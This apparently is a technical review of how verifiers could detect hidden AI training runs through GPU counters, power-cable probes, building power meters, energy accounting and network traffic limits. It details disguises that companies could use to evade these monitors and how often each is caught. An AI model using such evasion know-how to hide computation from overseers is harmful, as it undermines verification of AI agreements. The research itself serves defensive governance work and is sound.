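Current products have this weakness. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that the controlling machine can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a Manifund project that follows up the counter study, says that flaws in Nvidia's software, and the mere presence of an operating system alongside the job, could let someone insert false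 readings. The plan is to build a test rig with external sensors, including a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors.

The protected, signed reporting that Rahman and Tajdari call for would close much of this gap. Each chip would hold a secret key that the operator couldn't extract. The verifier would send the chip a fresh random number, and the chip would return its readings, that number, and a signature computed from both. Any later change to the readings would make the signature invalid, and an old recording would contain the wrong number. The path from the sensor to the signing circuit also needs protection, because otherwise the chip could sign a false reading.

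Such protections might not stop a determined owner. Nvidia's existing protections don't cover advanced physical attacks. Monfared and colleagues list several successful attacks on secure enclaves, the parts of Intel and AMD processors that are supposed to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine.

Monfared and colleagues study what a verifier can learn without trusting either the GPU or the machine controlling it. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which should come late if another job is using the same parts of the chip. The researchers built three puzzles, based on repeated hashing, a long chain of calculations that can't run in parallel, and large matrix multiplications of the kind AI models use. On an Nvidia T4, an older and smaller chip, a language model with 7 billion parameters delayed answers to the hashing puzzle more than one with 1.1 billion did.

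Their fourth test checks whether a chip's memory is free for the verifier to use. The verifier fills much of it with random data, 60 GB on an H100, and at unpredictable times requests a calculation that needs that data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for something else, the calculation takes more than 350 milliseconds longer. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same chip, part of the random data no longer fit, and the delay revealed this.

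Rahman and Tajdari describe this work as a way to detect training on untrusted machines, but the experiments measured only interference from inference. The tests can indicate that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but not which job it is running. Monfared and colleagues give no false-alarm or missed-detection rates and leave the choice of thresholds to later work. The memory test could help check a claim that a chip is idle, but a serving chip that holds 31 GB of weights, as in the earlier trillion-parameter example, would have no room for the verifier's 60 GB.

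The verifier must also make sure the response comes from the right chip. Monfared and colleagues propose using tiny rounding differences to identify the GPU model, but these can't distinguish one H100 from another. That is a serious limitation when a company has a hundred thousand identical GPUs.

### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoid the GPU's software. They put a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changing current through its magnetic field, around the power cables of a single H200. The coil belongs to the verifier and records how the current fluctuates, taking about 10 million measurements a second. It can't measure steady current, so it gives no reading of average power or total energy.

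They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work and another 680 recordings of disguised training. The undisguised work consisted of inference and three kinds of training on each of 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, plus 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. When tested on models absent from its training data, a two-stage random forest, this time using 30 measurements per recording, sorted undisguised work into training, inference and non-AI computation with 97 percent accuracy. Always guessing the most common class would have given 55 percent.

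The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. During the forward and backward passes, the chip does dense arithmetic and draws a lot of current. The update does little arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory, so memory speed limits it and the current briefly dips. The coil can detect a dip lasting a fraction of a second, but a counter read once a second may miss it.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, again leaving each one out of the training data in turn. The table's detection ranges are 95 percent intervals across the 17 models. The last column gives the loss of training speed, in tokens per second, for the four models where they list it.

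| Type of disguise | Detector trained on ordinary work only | Detector trained on other disguises | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breaking up the optimizer update** | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| **Throttling** | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| **Mixing training with inference** | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| **Mixing LoRA with inference** | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

LoRA mixed with inference was again the hardest case. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the dip left by an update, and detection rose to at least 98 percent. They set the rule's threshold using only ordinary recordings, but they had designed the rule itself for this disguise, so the 98 percent is not a fully held-out result. A rate of 48 to 88 percent is a better guide to how the detector might perform on a new disguise that is equally difficult. The rule also added some false alarms on held-out recordings, though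 none on the recordings used to set its threshold.

The counter study's average accuracy on held-out disguises, including those from attackers who knew the classifier, is 92.2 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp give it as 98.2 percent, but that is the study's accuracy over the whole corpus. The current probe appears to do better on the one disguise the two studies roughly share, and it uses only five seconds of data. However, it was tested on four disguises rather than twenty, and none came from an attacker with access to the classifier.

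The losses of speed give some support to the claim that disguise slows training substantially. The illustrative run of 10^26 operations, which takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s, would take about 40 days at the smallest loss and 94 at the largest. Scher and Thiergart's example of a 20 percent loss from disguise looks low beside these figures, but a company with spare chips could make up for the smaller losses. The probe also caught the disguise with the smallest loss every time. LoRA limits how much a model can change, which tokens per second don't measure, so it is plausible mainly as a way to adapt an existing model in secret.

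### From one server to a frontier cluster

Both studies were far smaller than a frontier run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters. Their whole corpus totals about five GPU-days (117 GPU-hours), compared with 2.9 million GPU-days for the illustrative run. Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU.

Larger runs may be easier to spot. In the counter study, held-out detection was at least 99.6 percent for each of the four families of disguise that spread training over several GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the regular exchange of data between GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection within a server. But none of their nine counters measures NVLink traffic, which they list as a possible addition to a richer monitor. The classifier must be picking up the exchange indirectly, perhaps through its effect on power and processor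 use. Connections between servers work differently, so these indirect signs may change in a cluster of thousands of servers. The attackers who knew the classifier used only single GPUs, so attacks that combine inside knowledge with many GPUs remain untested.

Reading the counters once a second is too slow to follow the cycle of a frontier run, which also lasts about a second. Following a cycle takes more than two readings per repetition, and with fewer, the regular pattern could turn into a slow drift or disappear. More frequent readings would probably fix this, since Gargiulo and Kulp note that the counters update tens of times a second, but nobody has shown how the accuracy would change.

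The optimizer update would look different too. In the illustrative run, 1,000 chips share each copy of the model, so each chip updates a billion parameters. With the standard optimizer, that means reading and writing about 28 GB, which takes an H100 roughly 8 milliseconds of a 1.5-second step. The single GPU in the probe study had 4 to 21 times as many parameters to update. But chips in a large run also exchange gradients, and their power drops while they wait. That drop might merge with the one during the update to form a longer, more visible dip, or it might hide the update. An experiment on one GPU can't show which would happen.

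The studies also lack recordings of real serving. For inference, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only prefill-style passes, with no decode. Prefill closely resembles training, which made the comparison hard in one respect. But memory speed limits both decode and the optimizer update, so a server that switches between prefill and decode might also produce dips. Rahman and Tajdari recorded language models generating text, but they acknowledge that they had no server handling many users at once. False-alarm rates from either study may therefore not hold for real serving, a company's busiest and most ordinary kind of work.

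Better data would settle many of these points. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a forum post proposing a shared archive of readings, argues that such data is hard to get because frontier companies have runs of the right size but probably won't label and publish the data, while independent researchers can label their data but lack the machines. The post suggests starting with publicly funded projects such as Apertus, an open Swiss model developed on a cluster with over 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Such recordings would help characterize honest training at scale, but studying disguised training would still require separate, expensive experiments.

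Probes have practical problems that counters don't. Someone has to install them, protect them from tampering and probably keep visiting the site. At 10 million readings a second and two bytes each, 100,000 probes would produce 2 TB of data every second. But almost all the useful signal lies at low frequencies. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the number of readings by a factor of 256, which would reduce the data to less than 8 GB a second, accuracy was still about 95 percent. A verifier could also probe only a sample of chips, provided the company couldn't predict which ones and schedule its jobs around them. The same recordings can be used for a signature check, which *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests against Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier.

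A company may also object to what a probe could reveal. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used the electrical and magnetic emissions of GPUs to reconstruct the structure of neural networks and some of their weights. The company's own safety staff may already have access to this information, but an outside auditor would not. Kimpson and colleagues expect that agreements relying on external sensors will rarely allow measurements this close to the GPU, so they put their meter further away, where it measures the power of many machines at once.

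## What a building's power reveals about the kind and amount of work

A meter on a building's supply cable records only the total power drawn by everything behind it. The shape of the power curve over a few minutes can help a verifier tell whether a training run is under way, and the total energy used over weeks can help estimate how much computation the chips have done. Kimpson and colleagues have studied both uses in separate papers, and their results are much more encouraging for detecting a run than for measuring how much computation was done.

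### Why training has a rhythm

In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips do the heavy arithmetic of a step at the same time, then exchange gradients, drawing less power during the exchange. Kimpson and colleagues simulate this with a model that Ko and Zhu built from published measurements in 2025 to study how AI affects power grids. In their simulation, arithmetic takes 55 to 80 percent of each step, power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange, and the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second.

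Because the chips dip at the same moment, their dips add up. If 100,000 chips each draw 850 watts at their peak, as in the simulations, and drop by 30 percent, the building's power swings by about 25 megawatts. If the chips dipped at random moments, the ups and downs would mostly cancel, leaving fluctuations of around a tenth of a megawatt. Scher and Thiergart quote Meta's report of sudden changes of tens of megawatts across a data centre during the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

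Serving has no such common beat. A server generating text also works in steps, but it adds and removes requests during each step, so the amount of work keeps changing. New prompts arrive at random times, and separate copies of the model don't wait for one another. On a graph of power variation by frequency, training therefore appears as a narrow peak, which engineers call a line, and serving appears as a broad hump.

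The frequency of the training line also changes during a run. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating GPU or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. A run that begins at 0.9 steps a second may be doing 0.8 a few minutes later. This makes it less reliable to test for training by looking for a sharp peak at one fixed frequency. In the simulations, this test caught 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm, 59 percent when the rhythm typically wandered by 0.1 hertz (Hz, or cycles a second), and 23 percent when it wandered by 0.4 Hz.

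### Following a line that moves

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves, where researchers also look for a faint tone that changes pitch. It uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard way to find the best path through a sequence of uncertain states. Their detector works on five minutes of readings at a time:

1. It cuts the readings into 16-second frames, each overlapping the one before by half, which gives 36 frames.
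2. In each frame, it measures the power variation in 23 narrow frequency bands between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The contrast of a band is the logarithm of its value divided by the median across the bands.
3. It picks one band per frame to form the path with the highest possible score:

V = (1/36) × [total contrast along the path − number of bands moved between frames]

4. It raises an alarm if V is above a threshold that only 1 percent of simulated windows from a compliant site exceed.

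The deduction for movement separates training from serving. A training line drifts slowly, so a path can follow it with small deductions and collect high contrast in nearly every frame. Serving produces bright spots at scattered frequencies, and a path that jumped between them would lose more in deductions than it gained in contrast. In one example, a trace with only serving scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

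At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every undisguised run when the rhythm's frequency wandered by up to 0.4 Hz. It detected 96 percent of them when the frequency wandered by 1.5 Hz, which is more than the width of the search range.

The meter can be fairly simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection falls to 33 percent. If the meter filters out fast changes before sampling, as many instruments do, it needs about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range. The monitoring already installed in a data centre may be too slow, so a verifier would probably have to install its own meters. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), an operator's account of running a large training cluster, describes a system that reads critical electrical equipment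 every three seconds at best.

### What it costs to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight types of disguise at 46 settings in all, and the tracker caught at least 95 percent of runs at 43 of those settings. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid most five-minute windows, with one version hiding 55 percent and another 73 percent.

Neither version of the disguise slows the chips, but both make the model learn less from the same text. To measure this effect, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens, with and without the disguise. The version that hid 55 percent of windows needed 267 percent more computation to reach the same loss (the model's prediction error), and the version that hid 73 percent needed 93 percent more. At those rates, the illustrative 29-day run would take 106 days with the first version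 and 56 days with the second.

These penalties come from a model about 33,000 times smaller than the trillion-parameter example and may not hold at that scale. For the version with the larger penalty, theory predicts a penalty anywhere from 53 to 184 percent, depending on how noisy the gradients are, which varies between runs. The version with the smaller penalty is more worrying in any case, because it is also harder to detect.

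A run that hides in most windows still has to hide for weeks. There are 288 five-minute windows in a day, so a compliant site with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would set off about three alarms daily, and a single alarm means little. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. For each one they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated compliant windows that score at least as high, and convert it to

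e = 1 / (2√p).

The verifier multiplies the windows' e values together as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with a p of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five such windows in a row are enough to raise an alarm. An average window, with a p of 0.5, multiplies it by 0.7. At a compliant site e averages 1. If the compliant windows are also independent of one another, which might not be true at a real site, a theorem guarantees that the product has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated compliant days, three produced an alarm.

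With this test, the tracker caught every run using the 55 percent version within six hours. It caught 44 percent of runs using the better version within an hour and 87 percent within a day. Watching for longer would catch few of the remaining 13 percent, because for nearly all of them the product doesn't grow on average.

### What else sets off the alarm

All these results come from simulated power. Ko and Zhu could not check their model of training power against a whole facility, because operators keep such measurements private. The serving model has weaker support, since Kimpson and colleagues wrote it from published descriptions of how servers schedule requests and have not compared it with real readings. The false-alarm rate depends directly on that model. The results also cover only training that synchronises at every step, at a rhythm within the search range.

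Loads other than training can also produce a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five with a training-like cycle, including inference requests arriving in regular bursts and the oscillation of a chip's own power-control circuit. They gave the verifier more elaborate classifiers than the tracker alone, but every classifier labelled at least 97 percent of the traces from each load as training. One of the five loads does all the arithmetic of training and then discards the weight update. No power meter can distinguish it from real training, however fast it samples, because the chips do the same work until that last step.

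These false alarms matter because a company could use them to explain away an alarm set off by its own secret training run. If its records listed the cluster as running an evaluation sweep, which can have a regular cycle of its own, the company could say the alarm was expected. The verifier would then need other evidence to determine whether the cluster was training a model.

### A run that uses a tenth of the site

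In the simulations, the hidden run uses 90 percent of the site's AI power, but a large company could hide a frontier run in a much smaller share. If the run used 10 percent and serving used most of the rest, the run's 30 percent dip in power would lower the site's AI power by only 3 percent.

Whether the tracker would find such a run depends on how noisy the serving is. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately made theirs noisy by treating it as a single server whose power typically fluctuates by 40 percent of its peak, or 36 percent of the site's AI power if serving has a nine-tenths share. Fluctuations that large would hide a 3 percent dip. But a real site runs many copies of its models, and independent fluctuations partly cancel. With 1,000 independent copies, the 36 percent would shrink to about 1.1 percent, spread over a wide range of frequencies, and a 3 percent dip at one frequency would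 probably stand out. This is only a rough calculation from the paper's parameters, and measurements at a working site would be far more useful.

Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run's share of power to as little as 20 percent in one test, and the tracker missed nothing. But they gave the freed power to other training and fine-tuning jobs, so the simulated site did no serving. They also detected a run every time when it shared its meter equally with unrelated work, but that run's share was still five times that of a run using a tenth of the load.

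A verifier could improve its chances of detecting a hidden run by metering smaller parts of the building. A run that uses a tenth of the site may draw nearly all the power in some rows of racks, and readings from one of those rows would be close to the simulated case. More meters would produce more false alarms, but ten meters with a daily false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent each would produce only about one every hundred days.

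Legitimate training on the same site is a harder problem because the tracker scores only the best path, and a large declared run would supply that path in every window. To look for a second run, the verifier would have to know the rhythm of each declared one, remove it from the readings, and search what remained. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test this. At a company running dozens of experiments, the verifier might find dozens of lines and would still have to work out which job produced each one.

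### Power smoothing

The power swings of training can destabilise the electricity grid, so operators have a reason to flatten them even when they have nothing to hide. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply for AI racks, reports that some new data centres have been refused because of such swings. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes recommended connection rules that would limit how strongly a site's demand may oscillate at different frequencies. A flat power curve may therefore show only that a company is limiting its effect on the grid.

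Some designs store energy inside the rack. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that handles up to 10 kilowatts, needs no software changes and costs $3,500 in parts. A 100-megawatt site would need 10,000 of them, or $35 million in parts, which is small compared with the price of the chips. The *EasyRider* supply spreads millisecond jumps in power over thirty seconds or more. If it acted like a thirty-second average, it would shrink a one-second power cycle to about 1 percent of its size.

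Large batteries that serve a whole site are a less mature way to smooth the power draw of AI training. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls them promising but says that nobody has yet solved the control problem well enough for high-performance smoothing.

Software can smooth out the power swings from training without new equipment. The operator in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization* kept its chips busy with throwaway calculations whenever power would otherwise have dipped. The operator reports that this "completely mitigated" the pulses on a large training cluster and slowed the work by less than 3 percent. It also pays for the wasted electricity, but the combined overhead is still far below the 93 percent penalty of the best disguise in the Viterbi study.

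This seriously weakens the claim that hiding the rhythm adds a large overhead. Kimpson and colleagues estimated the overhead only for disguises that change the training schedule, and did not model energy storage. But the tracker may need very little signal. One of their eight disguises raised the power during the dips, much as the software smoother does, and the tracker still caught every run in the simulations. Nobody has published a test of the tracker on readings from a cluster with smoothing switched on, which would be more informative than further simulations.

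If a battery smooths the power a building draws, a verifier can still detect the swings from training by measuring between the battery and the chips. A meter on the battery would also show the rhythm, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of storage methods, describes capacitors inside the servers that absorb the fastest swings, so the verifier might have to measure there too. If software or firmware does the smoothing, the chips draw steady power, and moving the meter doesn't help. A fast probe on a single GPU's power cable might still distinguish real work from filler, though no one has tested this.

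### Energy does not count tokens

Before the tracker, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggested using energy to check the amount of computation, by looking for data centres that used more energy than their reported work should need. Rahman and Tajdari's ratio, about three times as much energy for training as for inference on the same text, could make that test more precise if the verifier also had a token count.

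Companies count tokens to bill customers, so a verifier might divide the energy used by the token count and check whether the result looked too high. But *Beyond Training* lists no vendor that offers energy accounting for individual inference requests, and rates the idea as speculative.

Better accounting would still leave a problem, because the three-to-one ratio compares operations, not energy. Energy use follows the same ratio only when the chip is about equally efficient at training and inference, and it is often less efficient in decode, where memory speed is the limit. An H100 decoding a single conversation can read about 1.7 trillion 2-byte weights a second from memory, and it uses each for one token. In training, at the rate assumed for the illustrative run, the same chip processes the equivalent of 67 trillion weights a second, about 40 times as many.

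If the chip drew the same power in training and decoding, it would have to decode about 40 conversations at once to match training's energy per token, and about 120 to use a third as much. The calculation leaves out the key-value cache, which further increases the energy decoding uses. High energy per token could therefore result from either hidden training or decoding in small batches.

A declared training run can also involve more computation than the company reports. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, and the usual reporting convention doesn't count the recalculation. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a company that reports a run of 10^25 operations although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The company could be reporting honestly, but someone comparing its energy bill with its declaration would find 50% more computation than it declared.

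### How much computation a power meter can miss

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) quantifies this uncertainty. It considers an operator who runs declared and hidden work on the same machine, and a verifier who has a perfect meter but looks only at total energy. It then calculates how much hidden work the operator could run without making the total look suspicious.

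The total energy over a period is

E = r_dec × C_dec + r_hid × C_hid + E_0.

C_dec and C_hid are the numbers of declared and hidden operations. Each r is the average energy per operation, and E_0 is overhead such as cooling and the power of an idle chip. The verifier knows C_dec and E but can't see the other quantities separately.

The energy per operation varies a great deal. On an Nvidia A100, the number format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5, and the values of the data changed it by a factor of 1.9. The voltage matters too. The verifier can therefore say only that declared work costs somewhere between r_low and r_high, and it has no grounds for complaint unless the total exceeds r_high × C_dec plus the highest plausible overhead. An operator whose declared work and overhead are both at the cheap end can spend the difference on hidden work:

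C_hid ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C_dec + ΔE_0] / r_hid

where ΔE_0 is the gap between the highest and lowest plausible overhead.

Kimpson and colleagues divide this by C_max, the number of operations the machine could perform in the period at full speed in the declared format. They write h for the share of that capacity that the declared work uses, and β for the hidden share:

β ≤ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hid + ΔE_0 / (r_hid × C_max)

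The first term is the cover from declared work, which grows with the amount of that work and with the uncertainty about how much energy it takes. The second is the cover from overhead, which exists even when the operator declares nothing. Both shrink if each hidden operation takes a lot of energy.

Hidden work also needs time on the machine, and the declared work has already taken a share h of it. This gives a second limit,

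β ≤ (1 − h) × γ,

where γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one. On an A100, 8-bit integer arithmetic runs twice as fast as the usual 16-bit kind, so γ can be 2. The smaller of the two limits applies. More declared work raises the first and lowers the second, so the worst case is where they meet.

The measured values for 16-bit declared work are 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Hidden 8-bit operations cost as little as 0.51 picojoules, the overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts, and the A100's peak rate is 312 trillion operations a second. The first limit is then

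β ≤ h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 2.14h + 0.26,

and the second is 2 × (1 − h). They meet at an h of 0.42, where β is 1.16. A meter might therefore miss more hidden operations than the machine could perform if it spent the whole period at full speed on 16-bit work.

That is a worst case because it sets every unknown to the value most favourable to the operator, and there may be no real schedule that achieves them all at once. To test how much work could actually be hidden, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs on an A100. Both jobs in a pair did the same declared work, but one also did hidden work while its energy stayed within the honest range. The most they hid was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true limit for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

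Training would probably not use 8-bit integers. If the hidden work also has to be 16-bit, the worst case falls to 0.66. Scher and Thiergart note that developers have trained large models with 8-bit floating-point numbers, so this restriction is harder to rely on with newer chips.

The verifier can lower the limit by learning more about the machine or by assuming more about the hidden work. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

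| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden share (β) |
|---|---|
| **The declared work ran, in its declared number format** | 1.16 |
| **Re-running the declared work gives its energy cost closely** | 0.34 |
| **Hidden work costs as much as one of two measured AI workloads** | 0.071 |
| **The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip** | 0.059 |

The second row requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed and work out the chip's voltage from it. Without the clock speed, re-running the work hardly helps, and the limit stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues say no deployable method for observing the clock exists yet, so the lower rows describe what a verifier might achieve in future. The third row relies on an assumption about what the operator would want to compute, based on parts of one small language model. A different kind of useful work might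 use less power.

Even a share of 0.059 would be enough for a frontier run at a very large site. If the 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 were only as fast as H100s, their peak capacity over three months would be about 4.2 × 10^27 operations, and 0.059 of that is 2.5 × 10^26, two and a half times the illustrative run. This gives only a sense of scale, because it extends a measurement of one A100 to a whole building of newer chips, which Kimpson and colleagues do not do. They note that spreading work over many machines gives the operator further choices, and they leave the limit for a whole facility as an open question.

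The most serious difficulty in detecting a mislabelled training run is the assumption in the table's first row, that the declared work happened. The calculation can reveal only work done in addition to it. A company that recorded a training run as serving might have done only part of the serving it declared, or none. The energy attributed to the serving that never happened would then be available for training, and the total could still match the records.

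### How both results can be true

The two papers use different information from the same meter. Power is the number of operations per second multiplied by the energy per operation. If an operator halved the energy per operation and doubled the rate, the power curve would keep the same height and could keep the same rhythm, but the chips would do twice the work. The tracker would raise the same alarm, and the total energy would be the same. So a meter may show quite reliably that something with the rhythm of training is running but still be a poor measure of its size.

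Kimpson and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss what their energy calculation leaves out. They expect the timing of the power curve to help identify the kind of work, and think limits on how quickly a chip can change its power might also narrow the estimate of the amount.

At a company that trains every day, a declared run could explain the rhythm of the building's power draw. The total energy used could still be consistent with that run being considerably larger than declared, or with a second run alongside it.

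## Does training still need a fast network?

A power meter may not reveal the size of a training run, but a run that spans many racks also has to move data between them. In an ordinary run, the copies of the model have to combine their gradients at every step, whereas copies that serve users can work independently. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to limit bandwidth between groups of chips relies on this difference. The limit should barely affect inference but obstruct large-scale training, unless developers can train with much less communication.

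### What each job sends between racks

The back-end network of an AI cluster connects accelerators in different racks at very high speed. It carries gradients during training and sometimes key-value caches during inference. A separate front-end network carries prompts and answers, and delivers the weights when a server loads a model. GPUs within a rack also have their own fast links.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes connections of 400 gigabits a second or more as standard in modern data centres. A 400-gigabit port carries 50 GB a second. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, so with one such port per GPU it can send 3.6 TB a second to other racks.

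The gradient of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per value, is 1 TB. The rack could send that in about 0.3 seconds. Over a link limited to 10 MB a second, it would take

10^12 bytes / 10^7 bytes per second = 10^5 seconds ≈ 28 hours.

At 28 hours per exchange, the 1.7 million steps of the illustrative run would take more than 5,000 years.

Inference sends far less data than training. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares the two for DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 1.34 TB at two bytes each, and every copy of the model has to send and receive that much per step. With a 10-second step, that is about 270 GB a second, counting both directions. A group of 72 GPUs serving the same model might produce at most 10,000 tokens per GPU per second, or 1.4 MB a second in total, almost 200,000 times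 less.

Actual demand may be lower still. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verification methods, starts from the 480 trillion tokens a month that Google was processing on the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s. That is about 6,000 tokens, or 20 KB, a second for a rack equivalent to 100 H100s.

The contrast depends on keeping each copy of the model, and all the work on a request, inside one rack. If prefill and decode ran in different racks, the 7.6 GB cache for the earlier 30,000-token prompt would take nearly 13 minutes to move at 10 MB a second.

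### Training with fewer exchanges

Researchers have spent years trying to avoid an exchange at every step, partly to train one model on computers in different places. Rahman traces this work to local SGD, which Stich described in 2019. In local SGD, several processors each train their own copy of a model for a while and then average the results.

DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a low-communication version of this method. Each replica, a group of chips with its own copy of the model, trains alone for many steps and then calculates how far its weights have moved since the last exchange. The replicas average these movements, which researchers call pseudo-gradients, and continue from the same new weights. With 500 steps between exchanges, they send about a five-hundredth as much data as they would by exchanging after every step.

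Later versions reduce the time replicas spend waiting. In Streaming DiLoCo (2025), the replicas exchange one part of the model at a time and keep training during the transfer. Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) lets them exchange updates at different times, so a run can continue through partial hardware failures and mix different kinds of chip. SparseLoCo makes each exchange smaller. A replica sends a heavily compressed update and adds what the compression left out to the next one.

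Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, shows that combining infrequent exchanges with compressed updates can work in large models. Its developers trained it with SparseLoCo on 20 replicas, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. According to Rahman, compression made the updates 146 times smaller with negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. The two methods together reduced communication more than 4,000-fold compared with sending full 32-bit gradients at every step.

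A frontier run would still be much larger than any successful decentralised run so far. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, though that is a commentator's estimate. If each rack-sized group of 100 H100s trained its own replica, the illustrative run would have 1,000 replicas, 50 times as many as Covenant-72B.

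More replicas make the averaging less effective. Two replicas may each find a good way to reduce the model's errors, but the average of their weights can be worse than either. Rahman's simulator estimates the share of the computation that remains useful as

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep,

where η_H covers the loss from training alone between exchanges, η_comp the loss from compression, and η_rep the loss from averaging many replicas. For a model with 250 billion parameters and 50 steps between exchanges, η_H is about 0.91. The simulator sets η_comp at 0.99, on the basis of Covenant-72B. But η_rep ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and is the main source of loss in most of the runs Rahman simulates. Overall efficiency falls from about 80 percent with two groups of chips to 15 percent with 625.

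These figures are extrapolations from much smaller experiments. Rahman thinks they are generally pessimistic, and the experiments suggest that averaging harms larger models less. The published evidence doesn't show how badly a thousand replicas of a trillion-parameter model would drift apart. Google and other companies are working on these methods, and a frontier developer could have better unpublished results.

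### What an observer can infer from traffic

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether traffic between servers would reveal training. They connected two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, by 100-gigabit Ethernet and recorded the traffic every 15 seconds. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model produced an average of 2 to 3 GB a second. Text inference stayed near 10 KB a second. Image generation peaked at about 700 KB a second, and video generation sent less because each clip took so long to compute.

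They then trained the Llama model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB a second. An alarm for sustained traffic above 1 MB a second easily detected the run.

Loading a model also produced a burst far above that threshold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing for occasional bursts or looking at the total over a longer period. They also point out that loading sends data in one direction, whereas training sends it both ways. The company can encrypt everything and still let an observer measure the volume, timing and direction of its traffic.

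The experiment is a useful demonstration, but it provides little evidence about error rates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their thresholds partly by looking at graphs of the same runs, and they give no false-alarm rate for other workloads. Their largest language model for inference ran on a single server, so it needed little communication with the other one. A production model spread over several servers would send much more data between them. They did not test reinforcement learning, LoRA, or any low-communication method other than basic DiLoCo.

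The monitor also ran as software on the machines it was supposed to check, so it had the same weakness as a GPU's own counters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". An outside observer would need a device on every link and would have to make sure there were no other links.

Repeated exchanges of similar size among the same racks would be very hard to explain on a cluster that the company records as serving customers, but would reveal much less on a cluster set aside for experiments.

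### What a limit prevents

A physical limit on a link slows training even if no one recognises the traffic as training. At 1 MB a second, the 10 TB that the ordinary Llama run exchanged would take nearly four months to send, instead of about an hour and a half at the speed Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured. The DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take 28 hours, which is a serious delay for such a small job but wouldn't stop someone prepared to wait.

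The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict it. Plan A would remove the back-end network from monitored sites, cap the speed of the front-end network, and periodically wipe the memory in the racks.

Removing the back-end network would not be enough without the cap, because a single 400-gigabit port on the front-end network could carry the 1 TB gradient in 20 seconds. A rack may have several such ports.

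Proposals for the cap vary by a factor of more than a thousand. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests 100 KB a second per rack, five times its estimate of what text inference needs today. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use 1 MB a second in their small cluster. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a gigabit (125 MB) a second, to leave room for a rack processing images at full capacity, which the company estimates could take in 30 to 60 MB a second. Its design is untested, and the company plans to build such a system.

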